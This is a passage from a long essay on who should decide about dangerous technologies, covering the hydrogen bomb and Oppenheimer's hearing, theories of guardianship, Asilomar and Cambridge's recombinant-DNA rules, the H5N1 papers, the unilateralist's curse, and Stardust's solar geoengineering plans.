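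McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to two presidents, discussed York's argument in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between the options he was given, because no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough after holding back. But he thought an important option was missing, which was to propose a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. The United States could have checked compliance from outside Soviet territory. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something close to this, and there is no record that anyone asked them to explain it further.

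Bundy partly blamed secrecy. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised on the hydrogen bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs the country already had. When a senator mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television in November, almost nobody noticed, and Truman decided before a public debate could begin.

### How the government removed Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but kept his security clearance as a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write a 5,000-word brief for the hydrogen bomb, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, convened a three-man panel to decide whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. Strauss and Oppenheimer had disagreed about nuclear weapons for years (McMillan, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2018).

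The charges covered Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified on 28 April 1954 that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but had found his actions confused and hard to understand. He would therefore like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He added that if the question was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant the clearance.

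Teller was making the superior-judgement claim against a colleague. He faulted Oppenheimer's judgement mainly for differing from his own, and Oppenheimer could have made the same complaint about him. They were close to being epistemic peers, so their disagreement gave each of them a reason to be less confident in his own judgement, but Teller took it as a reason to trust Oppenheimer less.

The panel found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one. Smyth, the physicist who had doubted his own competence in 1949, dissented.

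In the government's defence, Oppenheimer admitted lying in 1943, which would worry any security officer. The commission's majority said it was relying on his character and associations, not his advice about the bomb. But the panel's majority had called his conduct over the bomb disturbing. His clearance was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have let it lapse. Rabi had similarly told the panel that a government need not consult a consultant if it does not want to.

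The government did not remove everyone on Oppenheimer's side. Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in stronger language than most, and he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. Still, any scientist with a clearance could now see that he might lose his position for giving unwelcome advice.

On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss, who then voted on the case. Granholm did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

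### Plato's guardians and what they would need to know

A defender of rule by experts could say that the problem in 1949 was the quality of the experts. Plato addressed this problem in the *Republic*. His guardians would study mathematics and philosophy for years, serve in junior offices, and begin to rule at about fifty. They would own no private property, so they would have little to gain from ruling badly.

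Robert Dahl examined this idea in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). He chose nuclear weapons because the case for guardianship is strongest there, since few subjects are as complicated and none matters to more people. He gave a shortened version as a lecture in Santiago, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), while a military government ruled Chile. Dahl noted that Confucius held a similar view. He also acknowledged that brutal governments had often misused the idea, but he did not think this refuted it, because democratic ideas would also fail if judged only by their worst uses.

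Dahl thought that guardians would need three things:

- moral understanding, to know which ends are worth pursuing;
- virtue, which for him meant both the ability and the will to pursue the public good;
- instrumental knowledge, to know how the world works and what a policy would lead to.

He tested the first by listing moral questions that anyone in charge of nuclear weapons has to answer. Is it right to threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out? If Soviet missiles were already on their way, what would be the point of firing back? When would surrender be better than continuing a war? He saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy were especially good at answering these questions. Their training was in other subjects and might have dulled their moral sense. Some found such questions so disturbing that they avoided them.

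Dahl's argument about virtue relied mainly on the record of governments that had claimed to be guardians. Their subordinates told them what they wanted to hear, and nobody had found a reliable way to choose good guardians or to remove bad ones. He also distinguished delegating authority, which voters can take back, from giving it away to true guardians, whose subjects can regain it only by rebelling.

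That distinction limits how far Dahl's argument applies to 1950. Truman was not a guardian in Plato's sense, because he had won an election and voters could remove his party in 1952, which they did. But people can reclaim a decision only if they know someone is making it, and few Americans knew about this one until it was nearly made.

Dahl gave experts more credit for instrumental knowledge but still found it limited. A specialist knows one subject well and has to neglect others. Dahl suggested testing anyone who claims a general science of ruling by asking for their policies in a dozen fields and having experts in each field mark the answers. Experts also depend on assumptions from outside their science. When American planners decided to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, critics relied on common sense about how rivals behave and warned that the Soviets would do the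 same. The Soviets did, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was proposing that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead.

### Why technical knowledge does not settle choices about risk

Dahl also thought that older writers on guardianship had missed that policies usually have uncertain results and that deciding which uncertainty to accept is not a technical matter.

Dahl used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. On average, each programme saves 200 people. Most people choose the first, but when researchers describe the same programmes by the number who will die, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive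 ones.

Dahl also imagined two nuclear strategies. One gives a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but a war would kill nearly all Americans. The other makes war likelier, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. He gave no figures, so suppose that there are 240 million Americans and that the chance of war is 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second. The expected deaths are then

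0.1 × 240 million = 24 million, and 0.4 × 60 million = 24 million.

A physicist can help estimate each of these numbers, but can't determine from physics whether a smaller chance of losing the whole country is better or worse than a larger chance of losing a quarter of it. People who agreed on every figure could still disagree, as the five commissioners did in 1949.

A critic can reply that voters have no special moral understanding either. Dahl would accept that, but he argues that if nobody is specially qualified to make the moral choice, experts have no better claim to make it than the people who would bear the risk. He adds that citizens who take part in such choices may get better at them, and that guardianship would deny them the practice.

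### Better judgement and the right to decide

Even if Plato's academy produced real guardians, David Estlund's question of what gives experts the right to rule would remain. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb may have been right, but being right would not have entitled them to stop it, or Teller to build it.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury sometimes convicts an innocent person, but its verdict has an authority that a private citizen's opinion lacks, even if the citizen knows better. This is partly because trials tend to find the truth, and partly because people with very different outlooks can accept that they do. The events of 1949 showed that there is no similar agreement about who the moral experts on nuclear war are.

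Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, objects to guardians for a different reason. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave has to stay on his good side. On this view, other countries were fortunate that the United States dropped no more atomic bombs after Nagasaki while it was still the only country that had them, but they were not free of American power.

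Some critics answer that this standard is too high because nobody could ever meet it, since a large enough group of neighbours could always band together and overpower someone. Pettit replies that people who could band together don't dominate anyone until they have organised to act. A government with a nuclear arsenal can't use this reply, because it is already organised to act.

In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit argues that people need both elections and ways to challenge decisions between them, such as public inquiries, tribunals and a separation of powers. He does not conclude that everyone must vote on everything. Outside checks of this kind work only if they are independent. At Oppenheimer's hearing, Strauss chose the panel, received reports on the defence and later voted on the result.

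### Secrecy, speed and badly informed voters

The best reply to Dahl, Estlund and Pettit is that some decisions can't wait for the public. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have a few minutes to respond, and a government that debates its war plans in public reveals them to its enemies. Many voters also know little about nuclear weapons and could choose badly even with time and information. If public control is impossible, the objection that experts lack the right to decide seems to have no practical use.

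Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), asks which of these conflicts nuclear weapons make unavoidable. She assumes for the sake of argument that nuclear deterrence works, and that a decision is democratic if citizens can control it through representatives or organisations, or by taking part directly. The table lists her main results.

| Limit on democratic control | Reason for it | Can a state avoid it? |
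|---|---|---|
| One leader decides whether to launch | Retaliation may have to start within minutes | Often, by retaliating later or consulting more people before any first use |
| Leaders hide whether they would really use the weapons | A threat has to be believable | Yes, if merely having the weapons is enough to deter |
| Governments hide costs, risks and past accidents | Enemies might exploit the information | Mostly, by keeping only technical details secret |
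| Citizens cannot stop a nuclear war once it starts | It needs few people and moves very fast | No |
| No institutions may survive to hold leaders to account | A nuclear war could destroy the state | No |
| People abroad live under the threat without a vote | The weapons can reach everyone | Not while separate states control them |

Speed matters less than it seems, because only retaliation has to be fast. In 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviets attacked Europe, long enough to consult some members of Congress. Even retaliation can sometimes wait, since missile submarines would survive an attack and could fire weeks later. India plans to delay its response.

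Governments want the decision made quickly partly for a democratic reason. If the elected leaders die in the first strike, unelected officers may have to make it. Van Buuren calls this a paradox, because a leader who must decide quickly has no time to consult anyone else.

Secrecy about intentions creates a similar difficulty. Suppose most citizens want their government to threaten nuclear retaliation but never to carry it out. If they say so openly, the threat becomes less believable. A candidate who agrees with them has to sound like one who would launch, so voters can't tell which they are electing.

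Van Buuren admits that avoiding these limits by delaying retaliation makes it less certain, since it would depend on some kind of government re-forming after a nuclear attack. Nobody knows whether the mere existence of an arsenal is enough to deter. Whether to accept some extra risk of attack in exchange for more democratic control is the kind of choice that Dahl thought experts could not make for everyone else.

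Neither speed nor secrecy excuses deciding on the hydrogen bomb without a public debate. Truman had 130 days between announcing the Soviet test and making his decision. The commissioners had unanimously told him that the weapon's general principles were too well known for public discussion to reveal any secrets, and the advisory committee had asked him to declassify enough for a public statement. The public knew little about the weapon in January 1950 because the government had told it almost nothing. Some voters would have stayed ignorant anyway, but that is a reason to let elected representatives decide after an open debate, an arrangement Dahl would have accepted.

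### What accidents and false alarms show about the guardians

Guardians might still earn some trust by being very good at the technical part of the job. Officials long controlled most of the evidence about how well they did that part. Van Buuren cites research showing that the United States, the most open of the nuclear powers, denied accidents and distorted their histories to seem infallible, and that its nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

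On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote that only a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The government released his memorandum to the journalist Eric Schlosser, whose *Command and Control* (2013) describes many such accidents. The book also describes how, on 18 September 1980, a technician at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman and throwing its warhead out of the silo.

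False alarms had simple causes too. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the London institute Chatham House examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

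Dahl also found failures in routine work. In 1982 the American warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. Bill Gulley, who was responsible for the briefcase with the president's nuclear codes from the Johnson to the Carter administrations, said that no president in that time could open it himself.

Defenders of the system can answer that none of these accidents or alarms led to a nuclear explosion. The switch at Goldsboro held, and in 1979 and 1980 officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. This is real evidence of competence, but there is less of it than one might think. In 1981 the Defense Department published a list of 32 serious American accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which had set off a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of one, the chance of getting through all 32 would have been 0.91³², or about 5 per cent. So the record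 makes risks above 9 per cent per accident unlikely but says little about risks of 2 or 3 per cent, which most people living near an air base would think far too high. (This treats the accidents as equally dangerous and independent, which they were not, and some of the bombs lacked the parts needed for a nuclear explosion.)

The people near Goldsboro had no say in whether bombers carried hydrogen bombs over their homes, and they had to wait 52 years to read what the government's safety expert thought of the risk.

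## Influenza research and the problem of the lone decision

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, partly because few others could afford the factories. Dangerous experiments in biology cost far less, and many laboratories can do them. When biologists began to worry about their own work in the 1970s, neither a technical lead nor secrecy would have prevented other laboratories from doing the same experiments, so they had to persuade each other to stop.

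### The pause of 1974

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared that it might cause cancer in people. Nobody could have made Berg stop. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the worry at first, but then discussed it with friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

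By 1973 biologists could easily join DNA from different species, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 its members asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but it held until an international meeting the following February. It probably helped that the pause was short, covered only some experiments, and would end at a meeting where the scientists themselves set the terms.

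### Who went to Asilomar and what they left out

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, experts who could help assess its hazards, and others chosen by the session chairmen. Fredrickson (1991) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the final list was Berg's own, and that the journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

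David Baltimore, another of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons, although he thought recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". One working group wanted the participants to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out of their draft. The meeting settled for a vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with the technology. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, says the organisers concentrated "on the means, not the ends" and also excluded genetic intervention in humans.

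The programme included an evening with lawyers, who told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish the job themselves. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, circulated the same day. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the technology wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Nobody from the group attended, and Jonathan King, a member, later said that a lone left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

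On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on a statement the organisers had drafted overnight. It allowed most of the research to resume, with safeguards matched to the risk. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped call the pause. The next day a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it supported.

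The scientists deserve credit for restricting their own work before anyone was hurt. A longer agenda might have left them with no agreement, and they could not have stopped a secret Soviet programme by debating it. But most of the people voting wanted to do the experiments, and people who lived near the laboratories had no vote, so the nearly unanimous vote to resume is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

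### How Cambridge claimed a say

Harvard University planned to build a special laboratory for the research, and in the summer of 1976 the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council held two public hearings. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", apparently meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists. On 7 July, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. It later added another three months.

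The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two suggestions. One was to appoint supporters, opponents and neutral people, but he expected the first two groups to spend their time trying to win over the third. The other was to appoint scientists, but the dispute had begun among scientists, and he thought he would struggle to find any who understood the subject and had not taken a side. He also worried about letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He therefore chose eight residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a businessman who had once been mayor, a nun and a specialist in infectious diseases.

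The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that the members heard 75 hours of testimony and reached a unanimous verdict. They thought the research could continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. For example, the city required universities to put laboratory technicians on their safety committees and to give specific safety training to the people doing the work, according to the National Library of Medicine. Experiments that needed the highest level of containment remained forbidden.

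The council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed banning the research altogether, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the rules. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, scientists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed by the citizens' work.

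The review board was an outside check that Asilomar lacked. Its members could question experts about the hazards and then judge what risk the city should accept, so they did not need to know more biology than Harvard's professors. Robert Dahl thought ordinary citizens were as qualified as anyone to judge what risk is acceptable. The case is weaker evidence than it might be, however, because the board mostly endorsed rules that scientists had already helped to write, and the scientists might have praised it less if it had banned the research.

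The city also had no power beyond its borders. Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, they would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. This is premise 1 of the superior-judgement claim, that someone will build the technology anyway. Ackerman used the premise to argue for regulating the research instead of banning it. Governments and companies have usually used it to argue for going ahead themselves.

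### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people. Doctors confirmed about 600 human cases between 2003 and early 2012, and more than half of those patients died. The virus did not pass easily between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

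The NIH had funded both studies. The American government then asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should print them. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out details that someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held off, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The journals had accepted the cuts in principle, on condition that the government found a way to share the missing details with researchers who needed them (Scientific American, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). At the end of March 2012 the board was still asking for a way to share them.

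In February the World Health Organization held a meeting of experts, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented further data. The experts favoured publishing in full, and the board's chairman, Paul Keim, was reportedly disappointed. The American government then asked the board to reconsider. At a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, its members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the two scientists and received a classified briefing.

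They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's, they voted 12–6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority gave three main reasons:

- nobody could readily misuse the revised papers in the near term;
- the results might help health officials to watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines;
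- other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused almost at once. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because health officials were poorly equipped to detect a new strain before it spread. They also warned that the mutations found in a laboratory might distract from those arising in nature.

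The disagreement over the influenza papers was partly technical, whereas in 1949 the five atomic energy commissioners had agreed on the physics of the hydrogen bomb and disagreed about which risks were worth taking. Eighteen people read the same manuscript and heard the same briefing, but the majority thought that the viruses in the papers did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought that Fouchier's did.

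Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's new advice. The Dutch government had also claimed a say, and required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. He received one in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

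The board may have been right both times, since it had different papers and more data in March than in December. Outsiders could not check this, because some of the evidence was secret. The order of the decisions is easier to criticise. The two scientists chose the experiments, and the NIH paid for them. The board learned of the results only when the papers were ready for print, and by then it could advise only on who should read them. Its members complained of this and said that reviewers should examine such work much earlier. The NIH, which had paid for the research, also helped to make the final decision.

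### The researchers' pause and the rules that followed

In January 2012, while the board's first advice still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers declared it over but said the work should not restart in the United States, or with American money, until the US government had set its conditions.

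Berg's committee had called for a pause before anyone did the experiments that worried it most, whereas the influenza researchers stopped after they had their main results. In both cases the scientists whose work was in question decided when to start again.

American officials then wrote a series of rules for *gain-of-function* research, the usual name for experiments that might make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. The first, a policy for reviewing federally funded work, came out in late March 2012, around the time of the board's meeting. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and two other respiratory viruses. The NIH lifted the ban in December 2017, and a panel in the health department began to review risky proposals before they received money. The panel approved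 new experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing it, and the public found out only when *Science* reported the decision in February 2019.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had revised or replaced that policy, and he gave them 120 days to do it. He also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money.

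That last request addressed an old gap in the federal rules, which mostly bind scientists through their grants, so a company that pays for its own experiments can avoid many of them. The Cambridge ordinance applied to research regardless of who paid for it, but only within the city. Neither arrangement covers every laboratory in the world that could do the work, and a single laboratory may be enough to cause a pandemic.

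### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. He thought they could "do little harm" and would be good for hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin went ahead.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case, among others, to describe a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the step will happen too often, because the person with the most favorable view of it decides. Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs were in this position at Los Alamos, where many people knew enough to help the Soviet Union and any one of them could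 do so alone.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that releasing some piece of research would have a true value of −1, so that releasing it would do more harm than good. Several scientists could release it, and each estimates its value. The model assumes that:

- each scientist cares only about the common good, and the value is the same whoever acts;
- each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1;
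- the errors are independent, so one scientist's mistake tells us nothing about another's;
- each scientist releases the research if her own estimate is above 0, without considering what the others think.

A scientist goes wrong if her error is greater than +1. In a normal distribution this happens about 15.9 per cent of the time, so she correctly holds back the other 84.1 per cent. The research stays unreleased only if every scientist holds back. The chance that at least one of them releases it is therefore

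1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58 with five scientists, and 1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 with ten.

With one scientist the chance is only 16 per cent, but with four it is even, although none of them has become more reckless or less competent. The model does not depend on people overrating their own morality, as psychologists find they do, because the scientists are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If they also overrated their own judgement, they would pay less attention to each other and the problem would be harder to solve.

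A scientist who finds that she alone wants to release a piece of research has reason to doubt her judgment. Suppose that the research was equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 before anyone looked at it, and that one scientist out of five wants to release it. Her yes cancels one of the four noes. Each of the other three noes is 0.841 / 0.159, or about 5.3, times as likely if the research is harmful. The odds that she is wrong are therefore 5.3³, or about 149 to 1. She may still be right, and may know something the others do not, but she would need very strong evidence of that. The strength of her conviction is not enough, because anyone who overestimated the research's value would feel it too.

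It is hard to tell how strongly the curse affected the influenza studies. We know of two teams that did the experiments in 2011, but not how many others considered them and decided not to, since scientists rarely announce the experiments they choose not to do. The case would closely resemble the model if twenty teams had held back, but the curse would explain nothing if nobody else had thought of the experiments. The later decision to publish fits the model less well, because the authors and both journals waited for advice when any of them could have put the details online.

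### Ways to lift the curse

The obvious remedy is for the five scientists to talk. They could pool their evidence and might find that one of them has made a mistake. Talking is harder if they don't know who the others are, and sometimes the discussion is itself dangerous because it spreads the information. The biosecurity board, for example, had to read the details of the influenza papers to decide whether they should be published.

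A scientist who can't consult the others can still be more cautious. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem. The winner has usually overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far a scientist should adjust in the same way, also assuming that proposals have a mean value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two scientists, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. In the example, the higher threshold would cut the chance of a harmful release by one of four scientists from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. They admit that real people can rarely put such exact numbers on a decision.

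Their third remedy is to defer to the group while continuing to disagree, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The scientists might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. They could even agree that only the tallest of them may decide, which works fairly well in the model because the decision no longer always falls to the most optimistic person.

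The table shows the model's results for five scientists. It gives the chance that a harmful release (value −1) goes ahead and the chance that a beneficial one (value +1) does not.

| Rule for five scientists | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Only the tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

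The second row gives an argument for exclusive control that doesn't depend on anyone having better judgement. If five groups could each release something terrible, we would be safer if only one of them could, even if it were no wiser than the other four. But the argument works only if everyone accepts the same group. If each of the five appoints itself, the situation is the same as in the first row. A majority vote is better still, so a group that cites the curse as its reason for keeping control should explain why it won't let the others vote.

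### When the group is wrong

The majority's 3 per cent chance of error assumes that the scientists' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all five have read the same mistaken report, which overstates the value of the research by 1. Each is now as likely to favour the release as to oppose it. The chance that at least one of them acts alone rises to 97 per cent, and a majority vote gets it wrong half the time. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share, and experts in the same field often share mistakes because they read the same papers and have similar careers at stake. The participants at Asilomar held many independent opinions about bacteria, but most of them had the same interest in continuing their research.

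On the question of who should vote, Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider the people who are able to act, but they point out that this may skew the result. Someone who decided years ago that the research was too dangerous may never have built the laboratory, and so would have no vote. They also describe a case where two out of three people who could act are in favour, while nearly all of the millions who would bear the consequences are against. Asilomar resembled a vote among those able to act, and Cambridge resembled a vote among those who might be harmed. The NSABB vote fitted neither description. Its 18 voting members were advising the American government about a virus that could have spread anywhere, and one of the two laboratories was in Europe.

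Deference could also silence people who are right. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and concede that, judging by history, it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession.

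They answer that we may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others. They add that Ellsberg might have imagined a vote among the American public instead of among officials with security clearances, whom the government had chosen partly because they could keep secrets. They also suggest that people in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. zachfreitasgroff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may still conform enough by instinct to cancel the curse, in which case telling them to conform more would make things worse.

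The answer about Ellsberg's voters is useful but too convenient, because a person who chooses her own electorate can usually find one that agrees with her. Hall, for example, could have imagined a vote among the people of Moscow. The argument about instinct is stronger, but it applies unevenly. Few civil servants will leak a document lightly, because they risk prison, whereas a scientist who publishes first may win a prize. Bostrom and colleagues think scientists are now rewarded enough for independence that the unilateralist's curse matters more in science than it once did, and influenza research seems a fair example. The possible harm also differs, since Ellsberg's critics feared damage to American policy and the conduct of a war, while the biosecurity board feared a pandemic. It is reasonable to let people act alone more readily when a mistake would do less harm.

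If everyone has a veto, no one can make a release alone, but any one person can block a beneficial step. The decision then rests with the most pessimistic person, and a beneficial step fails 58 per cent of the time, as the last row of the table shows. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution in this way.

A veto also favours the default, meaning whatever happens if people don't agree. The biosecurity board split twelve to six in favour of publishing Fouchier's paper. The six could have blocked it if the board had needed unanimity to recommend publishing, but any one of the twelve could have had it released if the board had needed unanimity to recommend withholding it. Someone has to choose the rule before the vote, and in 2012 the government, which had paid for the research, made that choice.

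## Stardust and private ownership of a way to cool the planet

Public money paid for both influenza studies, which gave the American government a way to influence them. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised its money from private investors and wants to patent and sell a way to cool the planet.

The method is called stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere, where they would stay for about a year and reflect a little sunlight back into space, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. In the company's paper *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) estimate that reflecting about 1 per cent of sunlight would return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. But Mathiesen and Hiar (2025), in *The Strange and Totally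 Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*, cite a Royal Society report that lists drought in sub-Saharan Africa among the possible side effects. The greenhouse gases would also stay in the air, so if a large deployment stopped suddenly, the warming it had been preventing would arrive quickly, which scientists call termination shock.

### What Stardust has built and promised

The physicists Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman founded Stardust, and Yedvab is its chief executive. Marcus writes in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that Waxman was once chief scientist at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Stardust raised $15 million at first and another $60 million in October 2025, far more than anyone had previously invested in the field.

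Mathiesen and Hiar obtained a confidential presentation that Stardust had shown investors in 2023. In it, Stardust planned a "gradual temperature reduction demonstration" in 2027, a possible sale of the company by 2028, and a large-scale demonstration in 2030, when government contracts would bring in $200 million a year. Full deployment could begin by 2035 and earn $1.5 billion a year. Stardust has since said that the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

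Stardust kept the composition of its particle secret until May 2026, when it posted six papers online, none of them yet peer-reviewed (Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). The particle is a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, half a thousandth of a millimetre across. Spector, Kislev and colleagues (2026), in *Composite sub-micron solid particles*, say it could not reach the full 1 per cent without heating the stratosphere too much. A second design, with a core of calcium carbonate, might do so but is still under development. They estimate that full deployment would take 10 million tonnes of particles a year and about 500 aircraft. WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026) reported in June that Stardust had applied for a patent and was still running laboratory tests.

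Yedvab says that the company will not deploy its technology until "global governments" authorise it (Meyer, 2025). The company also says on its website that it will not work with "entities likely to engage in irresponsible deployment", but both commitments are voluntary.

Yedvab had also said that tests of the particles inside a high-flying aircraft could start in April 2026. In May, SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a public list of such tests, still gave their status as "Undisclosed". In November, researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors to discuss cooling the planet, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). On 3 December, Kushnir, Spector and two others argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision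 would need.

### A start-up that asked nobody and a university that asked first

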